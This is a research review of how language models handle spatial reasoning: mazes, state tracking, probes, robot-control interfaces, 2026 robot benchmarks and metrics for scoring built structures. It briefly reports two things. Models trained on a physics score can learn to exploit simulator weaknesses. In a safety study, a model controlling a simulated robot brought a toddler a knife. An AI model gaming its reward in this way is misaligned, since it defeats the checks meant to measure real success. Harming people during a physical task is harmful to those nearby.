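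Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared giving a model mazes as lists of connected cells, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", and as drawings in text characters with `#` for walls. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of the 5-by-5 mazes from the lists and 34% from the drawings. On 7-by-7 mazes, it solved 80% from the lists and 16% from the drawings.

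The list shows which cells touch. In a drawing, two cells that touch vertically are a row of text apart, so the model has to count along both rows to work out whether they connect. The format made little difference for GPT-5-mini, which solved about 30% of the 5-by-5 mazes either way.

Gemini did better with the list than with the drawing on 5-by-5 mazes only when prompted to reason. Without that prompt, it solved 8% of them from the list and 34% from the drawing. Written reasoning raised its score on the list more than tenfold but didn't improve its score on the drawing. My best reading is that a list of connections gives the model something it can follow one line at a time. Li and colleagues used 50 mazes of each size. They counted only paths that exactly matched the reference, although some mazes had several routes, so they may have marked some valid answers wrong in both formats.

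### Remembering what is where

Each placement changes the scene, and the model has to work out the new state from the text alone before it can choose the next position. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internal workings of models as they read stories in which things were put somewhere, removed or moved. The models collected the relevant events all at once, at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating a record after each event.

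Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Older models in the study started well but often failed after a certain number of steps.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the events. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the small model Falcon3-10B passed 54% of the English items about changes to a scene, but only 5.6% of the events it listed were correct.

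Li and colleagues tested memory more directly by asking four questions about the same maze, with the last identical to the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes referred to its "previous analysis" and reused the distances. Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly treat each question as new. Repeating a calculation isn't an error, though, and it kept accuracy high on the repeated question.

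### What researchers find inside the model

These tests only show a model's answers, so researchers use linear probes to see whether it represents positions internally. Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to predict a known quantity such as the x coordinate. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the layer contains information about that quantity. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

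An and colleagues used probes to partly recover relative positions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with R² peaking at 0.37 in layer 19. For the movement programs, they report a peak of 0.40 at layer 20 in their table but about 0.25 near layer 16 in their text. They could barely recover orientation from any layer, which fits the near-chance score. Even the better probes were imprecise, with predicted coordinates in the movement task off by almost two units on average.

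The information was strongest in the middle layers and faded sharply towards the output. An and colleagues interpret this as a failure to carry spatial structure through to the answer. Some fading is to be expected, however, because the last layers only had to produce a letter, A, B, C or D. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that probes reliably recovered x and y coordinates from the late layers of models trained on paths through small grids. Those models had to output positions, which may be why the coordinates lasted.

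A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. An and colleagues therefore ran the model on two movement programs that differed in one step, such as "move left" instead of "move right", and copied activations from one run into the other. In layers 14 to 18, this shifted the answer towards the other program's result. They also identified features that responded to spatial properties. Removing the most important of these cut accuracy by 14.5% on movement programs, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks, so the model does not seem to use one common map.

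*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about probes that recover real-world facts from language models. A predictor that knew only which group an item belonged to captured nearly all of the variation (R² between 0.96 and 1.00), and the models added only modestly to this within groups. A successful probe may therefore be picking up associations in the training text. This objection is weaker for An and colleagues' positions, which were randomly generated and so could not have appeared in any training text. Their copying experiment is also stronger evidence than a probe alone.

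### Four possible causes

**A missing record of the world state** is the best-supported explanation for these errors. Tang and colleagues observed directly that models do not keep a running record, and written reasoning, which puts the record into the text, helps most on long chains. It is less certain that the missing record causes the errors, because a model can also reconstruct the state correctly from the text. One way to test this is to give a model such a record. In November 2026, *The Missing Root* did so with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which learned to place objects in an internal workspace, move them, and read its answer from the result. It answered all the published multi-step examples correctly, but there are too few to give an error rate.

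The idea that **text is a poor medium for space** has been partly tested. The maze and grid experiments show that the same layout can be easy or hard for a model depending on how it is written down. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* also includes a version of its questions in structured notation. Of the twelve models with scores for both versions, ten did better with the notation than with English on questions about changes to the scene, but there was no consistent gain on viewpoint questions. Clearer notation therefore seems to help a model follow events but not work out how a scene looks from another viewpoint.

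The stronger claim, that text causes the viewpoint collapse, is still conjecture. The researchers predicted that a scratchpad would raise viewpoint scores from about 14% to 35–50%, and that a floor plan would raise them to 40–55%, but they had not yet tested either. The weak object-centred scores in *SpaceCast-Bench* suggest that a picture would not fully solve the problem.

**Arithmetic slips** seem to explain a shrinking share of the errors. An and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the failures on movement programs to arithmetic alone, without giving a figure, and Bai and colleagues found many arithmetic errors in their distance task. Both studies used small or older models. Snap's results from 2026 point to wrong conventions more than wrong sums, and *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* describes its failures as structural, such as confused frames. Code also moves much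 of the arithmetic to the interpreter, which adds correctly but won't fix a wrong sign, such as +1 for left when it should be −1.

One plausible cause of spatial errors is that **training data shows code far more often than the geometry it produces**, though none of these studies tested this. A repository might contain thousands of scripts that place objects but few records of where the objects ended up. The evidence is indirect. Models fall back on common pairings such as "left" and "west". When McPheat and colleagues replaced direction words with invented ones and gave examples of how to use them, GPT-4o's accuracy on two-relation stories fell from 60% to 14%. These results show that models depend on familiar wording, but they don't establish that models lack geometric knowledge.

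Training on more spatial data does not always help. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25.9% expected from guessing and below every general-purpose model. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on 5-by-5 mazes, it solved 81% of new mazes of that size but only 9% of 9-by-9 mazes. Researchers could test the effect of spatial data directly by training two copies of a model on the same code, one with the positions that the code produces and one without, and comparing what they build.

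### What written reasoning and newer models change

Small models' single-pass scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do when they reason at length. In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a model reads a description of a board with particles on it, followed by 10 to 200 moves and rotations, and must say where something is or which way it faces. GPT-5 scored 74%, while gpt-5-chat, the version without extended reasoning, scored 15%. GPT-5.4 later reached 99%, and Snorkel AI has archived the benchmark. The earlier models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before answering but scored about 15%, so reasoning alone was not enough.

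These results largely establish that the newest language models can track positions and orientations through a long series of explicit instructions. McPheat and colleagues' finding that accuracy collapses over long chains may no longer hold for these models, although the test has not been repeated on them.

GPT-5.5 led Snap's benchmark with 93.8%, and most models were perfect or nearly so on relations between objects. But the best score in the category covering vectors and rotations was 7 out of 12. Models also put objects at the wrong depth and moved things they had been told to leave alone, and they became less reliable when the prompt contained a large scene file.

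More reasoning did not help there. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% with or without extra reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 dropped two points, a difference of only one or two questions. Snap's explanation is that a longer chain of reasoning cannot correct a wrong starting convention. Written reasoning helps when a problem has many steps, as in *SnorkelSpatial*, but much less when the hard part is choosing the right frame at the start.

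Reasoning can hurt the performance of weaker models. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on English viewpoint questions from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. When models had to output a map of the scene in JSON, reasoning made valid output less common in 11 of the 13 models. Mistral-7B's rate of valid output fell from 70% to 7%, apparently because the reasoning text used up the space for the answer. Epoch AI notes a similar split on visual puzzles about rotation and folding, where written reasoning helped most closed models and hurt many open ones.

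Recent models still have difficulty with rotation problems presented as pictures. *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (October 2026) gave GPT-5.6 a standard psychological test of working out how an object looks after a rotation. Structured step-by-step reasoning improved its results considerably when the researchers also supplied relevant context, but only to a limited extent without it. One of the two problem sets had a coordinate system drawn in. Someone asking a model to build can do the equivalent by stating in the request which way each axis points, which way the door faces, and whose left is meant.

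## How words are connected to actions a robot or agent can take

If a robot already has a trained skill called "pick up the sponge", its language model only needs to name the skill, and the robot's own software finds the sponge and moves the hand. In other systems, the model writes the coordinates itself. The interface between the text and the robot therefore determines which spatial mistakes the model can make. The best-known designs date from 2022 and 2023 and used models far weaker than those of December 2026, but researchers still build on them.

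### Matching free text to allowed steps

The simplest interface is a fixed list of steps. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character carries out steps such as "walk to bedroom" and "open fridge". Its 42 basic actions combine with the objects in the home to give 47,522 allowed steps. The prompt contained one example task with its plan, then only the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", for the model to plan.

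Huang and colleagues measured executability and correctness separately. A plan was executable if the simulator recognised every step and each step was possible at that point. For example, the fridge had to be open before the character could take out the milk. Ten people judged correctness, which meant whether the steps would complete the task. A plan to wander around the house would score well on executability but badly on correctness.

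| Who wrote the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), free text | 39% | 29% |
| Codex (12 billion), free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched to allowed steps | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, matched to allowed steps | 73% | 66% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

People judged GPT-3's free-text plans correct more often than human-written plans, but fewer than one in ten of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator. A person can understand "Microwave the chocolate milk", but the simulator could not match it to one of its actions and objects. The human planners used an editor that offered only allowed steps, so all their plans ran, although the limited choice made some of them incomplete. GPT-2's plans ran fairly often, but this is misleading because the model often just repeated the example plan.

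To make more plans run, Huang and colleagues translated each step into an allowed one as the model wrote the plan. The planning model proposed several wordings for the next step, and a second, smaller language model turned each wording and each allowed step into a vector. A program compared the vectors to measure similarity in meaning, combined this with the planning model's own probability for the wording, and added the best-scoring allowed step to the plan. The planning model then continued from the translated plan. If nothing matched well enough, the plan ended there.

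This made about nine times as many of GPT-3's plans executable, but people judged fewer of the plans correct. Some steps combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and had no good match. Other plans stopped early because the simulator lacked an action they needed. A system can therefore raise executability by discarding part of what the task requires.

The model makes almost no spatial decisions here. It picks a verb and an object, and the simulator decides which copy of the object to use and how the character gets there. Huang and colleagues point out that the plans could refer to only one object of each kind, so the character could not carry out a request to stack two plates to the right of a cup.

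### Ranking skills by whether they can succeed now

A step can be on the allowed list and still be useless at that moment, for example if the sponge is in another room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system for a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had a repertoire of 551 trained skills, each with a short description, such as "find a sponge". SayCan gives every skill a score:

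score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed, given the current state)

The language model PaLM supplies the first probability, based on how likely each description is to be the next line of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a neural network that Ahn and colleagues trained on the robot's attempts at each skill. Successful attempts received a reward of 1 and failed ones 0, so the expected reward in a given state is the probability of success. The value function takes the robot's camera image as input, so its output changes as the robot moves. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a failed skill makes no progress on the task.

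Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, and the sponge is on a table across the room. These numbers are invented:

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed from here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the table | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, and the gripper would probably miss it. Using both probabilities, SayCan sends the robot to the table first. It then adds "go to the table" to the plan and scores all the skills again. With the sponge in reach, picking it up might have the highest score, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

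Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters approved 84% of the plans, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of good plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that tested awareness of the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), compared with two (18%) without the value functions, so this difference rests on only a few instructions.

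A plan also succeeds only if the robot can carry out each step. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer tasks, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the drawer movements failed.

The trained skills turn camera images into movements of the arm, gripper and wheels, so they determine where on the counter the can ends up. The language model never outputs a position. In construction, a value function can estimate whether the robot is able to put a block down, but not whether the design calls for one there. A pillar in the wrong place could therefore score as well as one in the right place, unless the language model's half of the score favoured the right one.

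### Programs that call perception and motion functions

SayCan also needs a separate skill for every kind of movement, which makes requests like "a bit to the left" difficult. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the language model write Python instead. The prompt listed the functions that the program could call and showed a few commands with matching code. On a tabletop robot, `get_pos` returned an object's position from a detector that analysed the camera image, and `put_first_on_second` moved one object onto another object or to a given position. In that style, a program for "put the sponge a little to the left of the cup" might be:

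```python
spot = get_pos("cup") + [-0.1, 0]
put_first_on_second("sponge", spot)
```

If the detector finds the cup at (0.40, 0.25) metres, the sponge goes to (0.30, 0.25). The model chose the axis, sign and distance of the offset. The detector supplied the cup's position, Python did the subtraction, and the motion function worked out how to grasp the sponge and move the arm.

Each part can be wrong without causing an error message. If the cup is 9 cm wide and the sponge is 12 cm long, their centres need to be at least 10.5 cm apart when the sponge points lengthwise at the cup, so the program's 10 cm makes them collide. If the detector is 3 cm off, the sponge will be too. The sign depends on the reference frame, which the model has to take from the examples in the prompt. In Liang and colleagues' tabletop examples, "right" was positive x, while in their code for a mobile robot it was positive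 y. A model that copied the wrong convention would write a program that runs but puts the sponge in front of or behind the cup.

Invented function names caused many of the errors in Zheng and Bordes's voxel-building test, but Liang and colleagues also found a use for them. When a program called a function that did not exist, their system prompted the model to write it. On RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 robot-themed programming problems, this raised the best Codex model's pass rate from 81% to 95%.

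They then tested whole tasks on a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. The multi-step tasks, such as putting blocks in bowls of the same colour, mostly required choosing the right objects. The spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, required computing positions.

| Test condition | Multi-step tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and details like those in the prompt | 97% | 89% |
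| Same instructions, new details | 98% | 73% |
| New instructions and new details | 80% | 62% |

The programs did worse on the spatial tasks in every condition, and new details, such as a different corner of the table, lowered scores only on those tasks. A neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored 97% on familiar spatial tasks but about zero on new ones, so the programs still handled new requests far better. Liang and colleagues expected their system to have trouble with "build a house with the blocks" because the prompt contained no examples of complex three-dimensional structures. They also said they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

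*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) had language models write plans in Python without coordinates. The prompt presented the robot's actions as imported functions and listed the objects in the scene, so the model could write lines such as `grab('salmon')`. The model chose the actions, the objects and the order, and the simulator or the robot's pick-and-place software chose the positions.

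ProgPrompt's most useful addition was the assertion, a line that states what must be true before the next action and what to do if it is false. For example, before the character grabs the salmon, the program checks that the character is close to it and calls `find('salmon')` if not. In VirtualHome, a separate language-model query checked each assertion against a text description of the world state.

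With Codex, 90% of the actions ran, but only 40% of the attempts achieved every goal. In all five attempts at "make toast", every action ran but the goal was not reached. Only one final arrangement counted as correct, so some sensible plans may have been scored as failures. When Singh and colleagues removed the assertions from GPT-3's example programs, success fell from 34% to 28%, which is within the variation between runs.

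Singh and colleagues left the assertions out when they used a real robot arm because they could not reliably track the state of the table. In the simulator, the assertions could be checked against the full world state. Most of the real tabletop tasks succeeded without the assertions. One plan applied the right movement to the wrong object because the model mistook a soup can for a bottle.

### Value maps over space

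In VoxPoser (2023), the language model writes a program that calls a vision model to locate objects, then fills in grids of voxels covering the space around the robot. Cells get high values where the hand should go and penalties where it should stay away. A motion planner then searches for a good path through the grids. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists VoxPoser among the systems that write spatial constraints as code.

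For example, suppose the hand has to reach past a vase to get to a sponge, and each cell on the path costs 1. A direct path of four cells includes two cells beside the vase. If the model gives those two cells an extra penalty of 5 each, the direct path costs 4 + 10 = 14 and a six-cell detour costs 6, so the planner takes the detour. If the penalty is 0.5 each, the direct path costs 5, and the hand passes close to the vase.

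The language model selects which objects matter and sets the reach and strength of their influence. The vision model finds the objects, and the planner chooses the path. This suits a request like "be careful of the vase", which has no single correct coordinate. It would help less with building an arch, because a smooth preference for the area around x = 4 does not guarantee that a block ends up exactly there.

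### Finding out which decision failed

One success rate covers mistakes of many kinds. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark set in simulated homes, separates four of the decisions that a language model makes when planning for an agent. For a request to wipe up a spill, they would look like this:

- **Goal interpretation** turns the request into conditions that must hold at the end, for example that the floor is dry.
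- **Subgoal decomposition** lists the states to reach on the way, such as holding the sponge.
- **Action sequencing** puts the actions in order, so the agent walks to the sponge before grabbing it.
- **Transition modelling** predicts each action's preconditions and effects, for example that wiping requires a sponge in hand and leaves the floor dry.

The benchmark also distinguishes types of error within a plan, such as missing steps, steps in the wrong order, and actions that the object does not allow. This is more useful for repair than a single score, because a misinterpreted request needs a different fix from a missing step, such as opening the fridge. All four decisions mainly involve relations such as "on" and "inside", so a model could get them all right and still put a block on the wrong part of a table.

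RoboEval, a benchmark of programs for service robots, classifies errors by how far a program gets before it fails. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) used it in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* to compare small versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on 80 tasks.

| Model | Python error | Broke a rule of the simulated world | Ran but did not solve the task | Solved |
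|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 77 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion, after reinforcement learning with simulator feedback | 11 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| 7 billion parameters | 5 | 19 | 26 | 30 |

The smallest model almost never got as far as the simulator. Training removed most of its Python errors, but it then failed at the two later stages more often than it solved tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 56 programs that ran to the end, but 26 of them did not do what was asked. Small models like these have since fallen well behind the best ones.

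### What models can do with robots in 2026

CaP-X, a recent test by Gao and colleagues, had twelve frontier models write robot programs using functions at several levels of abstraction. Success dropped sharply when the researchers took away the functions that people had designed. They attribute this partly to the programs not checking the positions that the detector supplies, though they are also promoting their own system that adds such checks. Small failure rates also compound over a long task. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time.

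*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation with images, also treats physical grounding as the main bottleneck in robot control. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movement is continuous and depends on its shape, its calibration and its contact with objects.

An alternative is to train a model to turn camera images and an instruction into movements without writing a program. This vision-language-action model makes all of the spatial decisions, but the words may have little influence on them. Gao and colleagues trained one without instructions, and it still succeeded in 92.3% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, compared with 96.2% with instructions. In that test, the model could nearly always work out what to do from the scene alone.

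General-purpose language models have become much better at controlling robots. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). Each model worked as a coding agent that could write and run code. For each of ten tasks, it had five practice episodes in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

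GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores out of 100 were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, and most models usually played a given melody on a toy piano without mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The conveyor task counted as a success only if the part was fully seated, so GPT-6.2 Astra could place an object precisely in at least one setting.

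Household tasks went much worse. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, 40 came from the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes in the other six tasks.

Models have also improved on real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports results from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored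 75 on a test with real robot arms, a much smaller gap than on the simulated humanoid.

The best way to connect a model to a robot may also be changing. Earlier tests by Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot in several ways. When the model chose from a list of preset motions by their text descriptions, much as SayCan's language model does, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier task. When it controlled the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder task, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. The test was small and run by a company that sells AI services, and the two GPT-6 Astra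 results come from different tasks. It still suggests that a fixed list of motions can limit a strong model, although such lists once helped weaker ones.

Speed and cost are still serious limits. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, describes the delay between commands while the model computes. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

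Across 21 language models in Playground's data, those with higher scores on coding benchmarks usually had higher robot ratings. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. But better coding alone does not account for the latest gains. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, which on Playground's scale corresponds to about nine times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same robot test. Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically for robots, though it says its public results cannot establish the cause.

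A model that reasons well about a situation described in text can misread the same situation through a robot's camera. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first using written descriptions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written version but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

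## How a built structure is scored

A built structure can be partly right, whereas a robot either puts the can on the counter or fails to. Some benchmarks score a structure by comparing it with a target. Others test whether it stands or works, or ask people or models to judge pictures of it. The arch with the short beam scores anywhere from 0 to 0.91, depending on the measure.

### Comparing a structure with a target

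*Exact match* is the strictest measure. A structure scores 1 if every cell agrees with the target and 0 otherwise. The faulty arch scores 0, as would a random pile of blocks. A good structure that differs from the target also scores 0, which is unfair if the request allowed more than one design.

*IoU* gives partial credit. If G is the set of cells in the generated structure and T is the set in the target, then:

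IoU = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|

The target arch has 11 cells. The faulty arch has 10 of them and no others, so its IoU is 10/11 = 0.91, although its beam falls under gravity. A perfect arch moved one cell to the right, with its pillars at x = 1 and x = 5, still stands. But it shares only four beam cells with the target, and the two arches together cover 18 cells, so its IoU is 4/18 = 0.22.

IoU counts every cell equally, so missing a cell that holds up a beam lowers the score no more than missing an ornamental one. A shift lowers the score much more for thin structures than for solid ones. A wall ten cells long that is shifted one cell along its length still scores 9/11 = 0.82.

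A scorer can separate a wrong position from a wrong shape by shifting the structure and keeping the best IoU. The shifted arch then scores 1.00, while the faulty one stays at 0.91. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering parts, does something similar with rotations, comparing a part's IoU as built with its best IoU over 24 orientations. For 164 parts built by the older model GPT-4o, rotation raised IoU by an average of 0.05 when the original part's base lay in the XY plane, 0.23 when it lay in the XZ plane, and 0.21 when it lay in the YZ plane. Much of the loss on the XZ and YZ planes therefore came from a wrong reference frame.

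*Chamfer distance* measures how far apart two shapes are. A program samples points from both, finds the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other shape, averages these distances in each direction and adds the two averages:

CD = average over G of (distance to nearest point in T) + average over T of (distance to nearest point in G)

With one point at the centre of each cell, the faulty arch has a Chamfer distance of 1/11 ≈ 0.09, because only the missing cell is unmatched and its nearest neighbour is one unit away. In the shifted arch, seven of the eleven cells are one unit from the nearest target cell, and the same is true in the other direction, so the distance is 14/11 ≈ 1.27. Chamfer distance therefore also gives the better score to the arch that falls down. Its advantage over IoU is that it keeps growing as shapes move apart, whereas IoU is 0 for any two shapes that do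 not overlap.

Many benchmarks rescale shapes before comparing them. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fits the generated and reference shapes into separate boxes of side 1, then samples 30,000 points from each shape. If the fitting also centres the shapes, an otherwise correct arch gets a perfect distance of 0 even if it is in the wrong place or ten times too large.

*Matching parts by position* suits structures made of separate pieces. The scorer measures the distance between every built part and every target part, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Pairing the closest parts first can miss this pairing. Suppose the pillars belong at x = 0 and x = 3, and the model puts them at x = 2 and x = 5. Pairing 2 with 3 first leaves 5 to match 0, for a total error of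 6. The best pairing matches 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for a total of 4, and shows that both pillars are two cells too far right.

The arch has seven parts, six pillar blocks and a beam. In the faulty arch, only the beam is out of place, with its centre off by half a cell, so the average error is 0.07. In the shifted arch, every part is off by one cell, which suggests a wrong origin. Comparing centres can miss an error. For example, a beam that covers only x = 1 to x = 3 has the right centre, so its distance is 0, but it rests on neither pillar. The scorer must also set a penalty for missing or extra parts.

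### Rules, simulated use and judges

A *rule check* tests conditions such as "no two parts overlap" and reports the share that hold, so it needs no target. Suppose the rules for the arch are that no parts overlap, that every part touches the ground or another part, that every part has support, and that the opening is three cells wide and three high. The faulty arch passes three of the four, and the shifted arch passes all of them. The check misses any requirement its author left out. For example, an empty site would pass the first three rules, so benchmarks often require a minimum size.

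*Simulated function* is the share of simulated runs in which the structure does its job. A cart that can steer would get through the shifted arch, but a cart on rails laid from x = 1 to x = 3 would hit the left pillar. Models trained on a physics score can also learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses.

| Measure | Arch with the short beam | Perfect arch, one cell to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
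| IoU | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| IoU after the best shift | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Chamfer distance (lower is better) | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Average distance between matched parts (lower is better) | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Rules passed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Cart gets through, with gravity | no | yes, if it can steer |

When a request is too loose for these methods, benchmarks use *judges*. For 100 realistic designs, such as medical devices and consumer products, Wang and colleagues rendered each result from eight sides and had a vision-language model, GLM-4.6V, score it from 0 to 10 on five kinds of feature and on overall similarity to the intended design. Three people with engineering backgrounds rescored a sample, and their ratings followed the same overall trend. Wang and colleagues limited these designs to single solid bodies because pictures of the outside can't show internal structure or exact dimensions.

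The judge gave much higher scores for overall similarity than for individual features. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all averaged more than 8 for overall similarity, but none averaged above about 5 on any of the five feature questions.

### Validity and accuracy in computer-aided design

Computer-aided design (CAD) benchmarks show why a single score is not enough. Text2CAD-Bench describes 600 parts in words, grouped into four levels, and the model must write a program for each in CadQuery, a Python library for building solid shapes. The *invalidity rate* is the share of requests for which the code crashes, takes more than 60 seconds or produces an empty or degenerate shape. The benchmark computes Chamfer distance and IoU only for the rest. The table shows results for descriptions of a part's appearance, with distances in thousandths of the box.

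| Model | Simple shapes: invalid | Distance | IoU | Advanced shapes: invalid | Distance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 44 | 0.59 | 68.0% | 93 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 53 | 0.54 | 70.0% | 70 | 0.25 |
| Text2CAD, a specialist CAD model | 11.0% | 220 | 0.08 | 2.0% | 234 | 0.04 |

Text2CAD almost always produces a valid solid, but it is almost always the wrong one. It would look like the best model for advanced shapes by a wide margin if models were scored only on invalidity rate.

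Accuracy scores can be misleading without the invalidity rate. When Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write CAD command sequences instead of CadQuery code, its IoU on simple shapes rose from 0.54 to 0.71, but its invalidity rate also rose, from 13.3% to 67.3%. Wang and colleagues point out that the valid command sequences were mostly for easier parts. Counting every failure as an IoU of 0 gives 0.54 × 0.867 = 0.47 for CadQuery and 0.71 × 0.327 = 0.23 for command sequences, a drop of about half.

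Gemini 3 Flash and GLM 4.7 have identical distances and IoUs to two decimal places on the second level, which may be a copying error in the results.

BenchCAD contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and drills. In its main task, a model sees four views of a part and writes a program that recreates it. OpenAI's o3 has the highest IoU of any general-purpose model on the list, at 0.50, but only 5.6% of its programs ran, so that IoU must be an average over only those programs. The last column below assumes the same is true for every model and counts failures as 0.

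| Model | Programs that ran | IoU | IoU with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.6% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extended reasoning | 94.0% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extended reasoning | 79.8% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, shown black images | 87.0% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues added the last row to find out what a model can score without seeing the part. GPT-4o's programs ran just as often, so the execution rate does not measure whether the model understood the picture. Their IoU stayed above 0 because an arbitrary solid in the middle of the box overlaps most targets to some extent.

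Editing tasks have an even higher floor, since the original part already resembles the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the share of the remaining gap that an edit closes:

score = (IoU of the edited part − IoU of the original part) / (1 − IoU of the original part)

Both IoUs are measured against the target, and the score stays between 0 and 1. If the task were to repair the faulty arch, a model that changed nothing would keep an IoU of 0.91 but score 0. GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning had the highest average on BenchCAD's edits, at 0.865.

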